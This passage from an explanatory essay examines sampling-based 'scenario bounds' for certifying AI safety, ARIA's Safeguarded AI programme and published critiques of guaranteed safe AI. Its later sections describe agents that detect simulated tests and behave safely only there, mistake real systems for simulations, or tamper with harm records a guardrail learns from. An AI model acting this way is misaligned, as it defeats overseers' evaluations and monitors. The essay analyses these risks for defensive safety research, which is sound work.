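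The guarantee assumes that the true theory is among those considered. Computing the posterior for realistic theories and finding the most pessimistic plausible theory are also hard, and Bengio and colleagues list both as open problems.

### The case for a scenario bound

When the sampled models come from independent real days, a scenario bound needs neither a prior nor a list of theories, and the distribution P can have any form. The policy can be a neural network that nobody knows how to interpret, as long as the engineer can check its behaviour in each sampled model.

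The method also forces engineers to state the crash limit, ε, β and P, so a regulator can challenge each one separately. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without any intervention by its test driver, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would complete the test 37% of the time, so the confidence is only 63%, which an engineer who has to report β can't overlook. Reaching 95% would take about three million miles without an intervention.

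The bounds are best suited to limited domains with good records or trusted simulators. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) similarly recommends the framework as a whole for domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots.

Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge public funding from two projects of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The agency also runs *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme that David Dalrymple launched and Ammann now directs. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", which check its outputs before they take effect.

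The programme has since changed course because, as Ammann explains in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), AI advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI systems and put the £18m set aside for it into tools for formal modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, though first-round projects continue.

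As of December 2026, ARIA is putting £22m into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove software and hardware secure. The programme ends in late 2027 and may still include demonstrations in energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials. Scenario bounds probably matter less to the new plan, because a proof that a program is correct for all inputs needs no sampling distribution.

### Catastrophes that are too rare to sample

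Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, wrote that most of its advocates expect proofs that complex AI systems in the physical world have a failure rate of effectively 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that the specification can itself include probabilities of harm, so the approach does not require a zero failure rate. A scenario bound fits this description, but its usefulness depends on how small ε can be. A one-in-a-million risk may be too high for a catastrophe, and certifying even that takes 11.5 million sampled models.

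Combining safeguards can help reach smaller risks. Dalrymple and colleagues point to fault trees, which engineers use to calculate a system's failure rate from those of its parts. Suppose the drone has an obstacle detector and a parachute, and each fails in at most 0.1% of models. If the failures are independent, both fail in at most one model in a million, and certifying the two parts takes only about 23,000 models in total. But a storm that disables the detector may also tear the parachute. Testing for joint failures directly would again take 11.5 million models, so nearly all of the reduction depends on assuming independence.

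Another way is to make failures harmless. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller flies the drone only while a simpler backup could still bring it to safety. The system only has to look a couple of steps ahead and hand over to the backup in time. Bad weather then leads to an early landing instead of a crash, and a scenario bound can put a limit on how often the drone lands early. But the backup is what prevents a catastrophe, so it needs a much stronger, worst-case guarantee, such as a proof that it works in every model of a set.

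### An open world without an agreed distribution

Zac Hatfield-Dodds gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* and attended the workshop where researchers drafted the guaranteed safe AI paper. In a comment on Ammann's post, he objects that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but current and near-future AI in general to argue that it is necessary. He also calls it "risible" to claim that we can feasibly build useful sound overapproximations, which are models that allow for everything that could really happen, and possibly more. Another commenter asks how anyone could model human psychology this way, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

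Ammann answers that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, it can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. She suggests showing that a virus cannot infect people by checking every protein it makes against every protein on the surface of human cells. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but that loss is acceptable for the sake of safety. She does not claim that the approach covers all AI risk, but she expects many narrow applications, starting with critical infrastructure, to add up to broad protection.

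A scenario bound avoids part of this dispute because it tolerates failure in some models, so it does not require a model that allows for everything. But it still requires a P, and for a question such as how an AI system's advice will affect millions of people, we have no independent draws to collect and no agreed way to weight the possibilities. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to a similar objection by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least makes them visible. That is true, but a precise figure such as 1.15% can make a weak assumption look better supported than it is.

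Hatfield-Dodds adds that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. This is a reason to avoid the word "guaranteed", and another commenter calls the name a misnomer for an approach that adds one imperfect layer of protection to others. Monitoring is still consistent with a scenario bound, because the bound depends on P still describing the weather. A monitor can compare the wind with the sampled models and ground the drone when they no longer match.

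He also called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender replied that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects would test the approach. Because ARIA has turned to cybersecurity, the first large demonstrations will probably involve software rather than machines like the drone.

### Opponents who choose the conditions

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, answered Hatfield-Dodds's talk by arguing that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find and exploit its vulnerabilities. His argument supports formal proof but weakens the case for a scenario bound, because an opponent can seek out the 1.15% of models that the bound leaves out.

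The engineer can partly solve this by sampling the weather and assuming the worst about people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing human behaviour as a set of possibilities and verifying the system for each one. Suppose a saboteur could tether a balloon at any of 500 places in the valley. The engineer checks the policy against all 500 places in each sampled weather model, and counts the model as a failure if a balloon at any of them makes the flight unsafe. The binomial bound still applies, even if the saboteur sees the weather before choosing a place.

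The bound doesn't cover attacks missing from the set, such as jamming the drone's navigation signal. A patient saboteur could also wait for a day on which one of the 500 places works. At a risk of 1.15%, there are about four such days a year.

### Agents that treat a test differently

An AI agent may behave differently when it believes it is in a simulation. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of deceptive alignment, in which a system undermines an evaluation by detecting features found only in the test environment. Suppose the simulated wind repeats every hour, and the agent flying the drone is careful when it notices the repetition and reckless otherwise. It passes in all 1,000 models, and the bound on its risk in simulated weather is true. Its risk on real days could still be 100%, and drawing more models won't reveal this because the wind repeats in all of them.

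The agent doesn't need to recognise every test. If it acts unsafely whenever it believes its surroundings are real, 1,000 passes show only that it mistakes at most 1.15% of simulated models for real surroundings.

The more realistic a test is, the harder it is for the agent to detect. If a detector watches complete flights, half of them simulated and half real, and guesses which are which, the best possible detector is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the total variation distance between simulated and real flights. The real crash probability can exceed the simulated one by at most ρ. For this bound to be at most five percentage points, no detector can be right more than 52.5% of the time. Engineers can show that a simulation fails this standard by building a detector that is right more often, but their failure to build one doesn't show that the agent can't.

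The opposite mistake, taking a real environment for a simulated one, is also dangerous. Suppose engineers test an agent's hacking skills and tell it that everything it sees is simulated, but accidentally leave the test connected to the internet. If the agent discounts evidence that its surroundings are real, it may break into a real company's systems. An agent's beliefs about a test can therefore make it unsafe even if it is not deceptive.

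Engineers can look for both problems by running the agent twice in each sampled model, once with a cue that suggests a simulation and once without. The model counts as a failure if the agent acts unsafely in either run, even if the action would be harmless in a simulation. The usual bound then limits how often the agent is unsafe with or without that cue, but the agent may respond to other cues that the engineers haven't noticed.

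A guardrail like the one Bengio and colleagues propose checks actions during deployment, so it doesn't depend on how the agent behaved in earlier tests. But it relies on a learned estimate of harm, and they ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in that estimate.

The agent might also tamper with the records of harm that the guardrail learns from. As long as the records are accurate, a theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. If α is small enough, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories on its plausible list. If the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can then block the agent's first attempt.
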